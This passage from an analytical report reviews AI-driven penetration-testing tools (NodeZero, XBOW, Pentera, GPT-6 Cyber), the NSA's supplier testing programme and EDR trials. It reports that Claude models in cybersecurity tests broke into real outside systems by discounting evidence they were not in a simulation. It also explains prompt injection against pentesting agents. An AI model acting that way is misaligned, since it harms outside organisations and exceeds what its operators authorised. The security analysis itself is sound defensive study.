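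XBOW's automatic checks resemble NodeZero's use of sqlmap. In the talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, XBOW researcher Dolan-Gavitt (2025) gives the example of an agent that reports an SQL injection. The system requires it to supply two requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time, and separate code then replays both and measures the difference. The agent can adapt its requests to an unusual application, but it can't bypass the timing check. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that a stricter check admits fewer false findings but also rejects more real ones.

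More recently, XBOW has reported a success rate of up to 84.62% on its own benchmark, a figure that Happe and colleagues cite. In March, XBOW (2026) said that "autonomous multi-step attacks are a current reality", but distinguished its own scoped pentesting from a full intrusion with lateral movement and data theft. NodeZero is strongest at lateral movement, so the benchmark score and the GOAD result aren't comparable. In May, XBOW (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the engine for its agents and stressed that the tools and software around a model materially affect its results.

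When Horizon3 launched its web product, Antani said the first generation of AI web testers did well in labs and on bug-bounty leaderboards but "wasn't built to run safely against real enterprise production systems". Antani named no company, though the leaderboard remark fits XBOW. The criticism is only partly fair. XBOW chose to compete on HackerOne because the targets there include real production systems, but a leaderboard doesn't measure how safely a tool runs on them.

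Pentera's design is close to that of NodeZero's web test. In The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026), Pentera describes a product in which an AI model decides what to test and deterministic code controls what runs. The article's best argument for this design is that it limits the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. A single malicious product review could contain such instructions, and no reliable prevention exists. Having a person approve every action isn't a full solution, because people who have to approve thousands of actions stop paying attention. NodeZero is also exposed to prompt injection, since its models read web pages and stolen files, and this is a good reason to keep exploits in fixed code.

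Novee is the most direct competitor on internal networks. It launched Infrastructure Pentesting in early access on 2 December 2026, so it has almost no track record. According to a sponsored article, *Novee infrastructure pentesting maps whether an attacker can reach your crown jewels* (Zorz, 2026), the customer installs a connector inside the network, lists what Novee may attack and names its most important systems. The agent starts with either no login or an ordinary user's login, and decides what to investigate based on what it finds. The report marks each important system as reached or not reached, and a log records the agent's reasoning and actions. The setup is very similar to NodeZero's. The main difference appears to be that an AI agent chooses the route, which may help in unfamiliar situations but makes the test harder to predict.

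Happe and colleagues note that Amazon made the AWS Security Agent's autonomous pentesting service commercially available in March 2026. Horizon3 therefore competes with Amazon while selling NodeZero through Amazon's marketplace and running language models on Amazon's cloud.

GPT-6 Cyber finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes exploits for them, which NodeZero's network tests are not designed to do. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run, and 588 of these flaws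 were previously unknown. The total was more than five times what a July study had achieved with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

At launch, OpenAI offered the model only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for approved security professionals who do advanced offensive work, and planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. The model may also still require skilled users. In May 2026, testers of the previous generation of such models found that the models could still need considerable human expertise to direct them and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

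A model like this could supply NodeZero with new exploits, which Horizon3's engineers would then test and turn into fixed actions. SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, is already developing another combination. A large organisation may have billions of attack paths, and an attacker would not always take the shortest, because it may pass through a closely watched server. SpecterOps (2026) is using OpenAI's restricted models to work out which of the paths that BloodHound maps are most dangerous and which change would close them. Staff still decide whether the change is acceptable to the organisation.

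## What NodeZero's results show about defences and AI-enabled attacks

When NodeZero takes over a customer's network, it usually exploits ordinary weaknesses such as exposed passwords and excessive permissions, and it often succeeds within minutes. Real attackers have begun to use broadly similar AI tools. Constant testing helps against them only if organisations fix the weaknesses it finds, and there is less evidence about these fixes than about the attacks.

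### The NSA's programme for defence suppliers

The most detailed public results from customers' networks come from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which offers NodeZero free to companies that supply the US military. About 80% of these suppliers are small businesses, many with hardly any IT staff. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, any firm can join if it has an active Department of War contract or access to the department's non-public information. Firms can then test their own internal networks without prior expertise, and retest after fixing a problem. Defense One's *New NSA tool aims to automate cyber-defense tests* (2024) reported that a pilot began in 2023 and that the agency's director announced the platform the next year as a replacement for much of the manual work of testing.

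Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work with these suppliers, presented the first results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reports that 20,000 hours of testing at 200 firms found 50,000 vulnerabilities, an average of 250 per firm. The firms fixed more than 70% of them, leaving fewer than 15,000 open. At one research company, NodeZero took five minutes to reach a shared folder of over three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

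Bickley attributed such lapses to suppliers' focus on their products, not to carelessness. Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025) describes a photograph Bickley showed of one supplier's cluttered office. Bickley said people there think about building good antennas, not about two-year-old vulnerabilities.

Horizon3 gives later totals on an undated page, *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*. By then, 713 participants had run 22,751 tests over 286,889 hours and fixed 23,454 weaknesses rated critical or high, or about 32 tests and 33 fixes per participant. The average test took 12.6 hours, so the 14-minute GOAD run was not typical of these tests. Antani, quoted on the same page, says participants closed 71% of critical findings within 30 days.

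These figures show that small firms can run the tests and that they act on many of the findings, but not that they suffered fewer break-ins. The firms volunteered, so they may be more diligent than most, and neither the NSA nor Horizon3 has published a comparison with suppliers outside the programme. A notice on Horizon3's page says the NSA does not endorse the company's products.

### What gets NodeZero in

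In the same Black Hat session, Antani drew on 20,000 hours of NodeZero tests, apparently the same ones. NodeZero took a median of 13 minutes to gain control of a domain, typically in five to seven steps, and its fastest time was 77 seconds. It obtained most logins without exploiting a known software flaw, guessing common passwords or cracking hashes. In a fifth of cases, the first login it obtained belonged to a domain administrator.

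GOAD may therefore be more realistic than it looks. NodeZero took its first domain there in a little over eight minutes, so at least some real networks can be compromised about as quickly as a practice network built to be broken into. But Antani did not say how many tests were run or what share ended in control of a domain. The median covers only the tests in which NodeZero took a domain, so it would still be 13 minutes if NodeZero had failed in half of them.

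Antani also listed ineffective security tools among the links in these chains, but did not say how often EDR failed to stop a test. The closest public evidence on that comes from a laboratory.

### NodeZero against Microsoft Defender

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested NodeZero against Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial security product that includes EDR, on an enlarged GOAD network of eight hosts. Both authors work at Horizon3.ai, although a later paper calls the study independent.

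A language model played the defender. After each attack, it read the records from both sides and chose among 26 Microsoft Defender settings, most of which can either block an action or only log it. It could add only two or three new blocks per round, because a real company can't switch everything on at once. Microsoft advises running each new rule in logging mode for 30 days first, to see whether it would interrupt legitimate work.

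Prinos and Brush ran four pairs of trials over nine days in May 2026. In each pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, started from the same baseline test. The baseline and follow-up tests came to 20 attacks in total. In six of the eight trials, the model settled on the same three protections, two against the theft of stored credentials and one against running commands remotely.

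Defender also has automation of its own, which can cut off a suspicious account and whose logic Microsoft keeps to itself. It did nearly all the blocking:

| Pair | Defending model | Blocks by rules the model set | Blocks by Defender's own automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 794 |
| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 12 | 607 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 762 |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 1,563 |
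| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 36 |
| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 0 | 926 |

The models' rules account for 51 of the 4,758 recorded blocks, or about 1%. In the last trial the model turned nothing on, and Defender still recorded 926 blocks.

One of the rules against credential theft did particularly badly. While NodeZero attempted this kind of theft 370 times, the rule fired 55 times, almost always on harmless Windows activity. Some real blocks may be missing from that count, because Defender reports such a rule at most once an hour for each process.

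Defender's automation was erratic too. Two baseline tests with identical settings, run two days apart, produced 111 and 991 containment events. When the automation cut off an account, it was essentially always the first one NodeZero had taken over. It left alone the other accounts NodeZero used, including administrators. NodeZero's route and timing also varied between runs, so Horizon3's word "deterministic" fits its individual actions better than a whole attack. Because of this variation, a change in the number of blocks may come from the attacker as much as from the defence.

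The most interesting result for customers came from early trials, in which alerts from one test carried over to the next until Defender rated the hosts as high risk. Defender then isolated machines, cut off accounts and stopped NodeZero's attacks, and several tests in a row found almost nothing. Prinos and Brush treated this as contamination and began clearing the alerts between runs. A real security team would not clear an intruder's alerts, although a first-time intruder would not have left any earlier ones.

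Defender could stop NodeZero, at least after it had detected suspicious activity. How often it would do so in a normal company is unknown. Prinos and Brush switched off Defender's cloud-based detection to keep conditions stable, and they report blocks without saying whether NodeZero still took control of the domains. NodeZero recorded Defender stopping delivered code from running in only 15 of 2,388 actions, but that count excludes the accounts Defender cut off. Prinos and Brush also cite a 2021 study of eleven commercial EDR products, most of which neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks, though those products have changed a good deal since.

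### A 59% fall in "game value"

In early May 2026, shortly before these trials, the same two researchers and six colleagues, including Antani, published a more optimistic result in *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model choose EDR policies from an approved list, while fixed code calculated the likely effect of each choice. With Claude Sonnet 4 choosing, "game value" fell by 59%.

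Game value is a term from game theory. Here it means the attacker's expected payoff after the defender has committed to a set of policies and the attacker has chosen the best reply. In a simplified form:

V(d) = the largest value of p(a, d) × w(a) over all attack paths a

In this formula, d is the set of defences, p is the chance that a path succeeds against them, and w is the worth of what the path reaches. Suppose two paths lead to a target worth 100, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 30%. The game value is 50. If a new rule cuts the first path's chance to 10%, the attacker switches to the second path and the game value drops to 30. Blocking only the second path would have left the game value at 50, because the attacker would still use the first.

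The 59% is a payoff that Prinos and colleagues calculated from recorded attack and defence data, not an observed drop in successful attacks on a live network. The baseline was a simpler program that makes whichever change looks best at each step, so the figure doesn't measure the gain over leaving the settings alone. Forty runs gave the same result, which shows that the method is repeatable on that data but is little evidence of how it would perform on other networks.

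The paper separately tests its mathematical claims on 282 attack graphs from real enterprises and includes a computer-checked proof that the system remains stable under attack. Horizon3 (2026) went further in its announcement, describing the results as validated on 161 organisations and saying that NodeZero could now adjust Defender's policies in live environments, with the assurance that the changes would not weaken the overall defence.

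The later trials against Defender make that assurance hard to accept. The proof is sound for its model, but it applies to a real policy only if the policy behaves as the model assumes. A rule against credential theft that is triggered mainly by Windows itself does not behave that way. Prinos and Brush now recommend adjusting a policy's expected effect to match what it does in practice. The approved list seems to be the stronger safeguard. According to Horizon3, the language models never proposed anything outside it in more than 420 deployments, which at least limits the damage a bad choice can do.

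### The same capability in other hands

Antani argues that defenders must automate testing and repair so that both run at machine speed, as attacks now do. Antani described to Infosecurity Magazine a future in which algorithms fight the war, with "humans by exception".

Recent intrusions partly support this. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) describes a campaign in which a China-linked group used Artex, an AI-based pentesting tool, against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. The campaign began on 17 October 2026, and the security company CrowdStrike published a report on it later that month. The targets included foreign ministries and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear technology. The hackers broke into telecom firms in three countries and planted a backdoor at about nine organisations.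 Once inside, they scanned the network and tried common passwords across many accounts, much as NodeZero does.

The group went after two hundred targets in under two weeks, which is a lot for one group. It left nine backdoors, a more modest number, though it may have broken into other organisations without leaving one. The tool seems to have helped the group reach more targets, but it is less clear that it helped against a well-defended network. In November, Google said that hackers had used an AI tool in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

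The Artex case also supports worries about tools like NodeZero, since software that finds attack paths for a network's owner can also find them for a spy. NodeZero should be harder to misuse than a tool that runs entirely on the attacker's own computers, because Horizon3 directs every test from its cloud. But that only limits misuse of NodeZero itself, and attackers evidently have other tools.

### Finding is faster than fixing

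In March 2026, the security figures Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. They also thought most organisations were unprepared, according to *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026). Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant and now runs Armadin, expects a near-term window in which "offense is uniquely advantaged". Chinese-linked groups already turn newly disclosed flaws into attacks in less than a day, according to CrowdStrike research covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*.

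The NSA's suppliers closed 71% of critical findings within 30 days, which looks good for firms with almost no IT staff but still too slow. The other 29% were open after a month, when an attacker may need a day to build an exploit and minutes to use it. More frequent testing finds a hole sooner, but it can't shorten the wait for a vendor's patch or the 30-day trial that Microsoft recommends for a new blocking rule.

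Antani's argument is stronger for simple mistakes. Frequent testing helps here because a company can delete an exposed password or remove an excessive permission the same day, without waiting for a patch. These weaknesses are behind many of NodeZero's quick successes. Horizon3's planned repair agents could save more time, but given the Defender experiment, it would be sensible to have a person review at least the changes that could interrupt work.

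### General models and permission to attack

Specialised products may also matter less than the general models that anyone can build on. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

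These were general models, and they got into companies that nobody had meant to attack. That is good evidence that the underlying models now supply much of the capability. It is also the best argument for a product like NodeZero, because the boundary around the model failed in these tests. NodeZero's boundary is the list of systems the customer has authorised. This protects outsiders only as far as the list is accurate, but it doesn't depend on a model correctly identifying a target as real.

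Testers need permission from a system's owner, even if they believe the system is simulated. Liability is less clear. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, deals largely with people who intentionally enter systems without authorisation, so it doesn't clearly apply to a test that reached real systems by mistake. The developer of the model, the company running the test and whoever made the configuration error might each be partly to blame.

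### How much time restricted access buys

OpenAI's limits on who may use GPT-6 Cyber should give defenders a head start. The research group Epoch AI roughly estimated how long such a head start lasts in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without approval, so once one catches up with the closed models, restricting access to those does little to hold attackers back.

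A six-month delay is useful if defenders fix problems as quickly as the NSA's suppliers do. It matters most for skills that only the strongest models have, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software and writing exploits for them. It matters much less for mistakes like leaving a password in a shared folder, which NodeZero was already using to take control of domains in 2021, without a language model.
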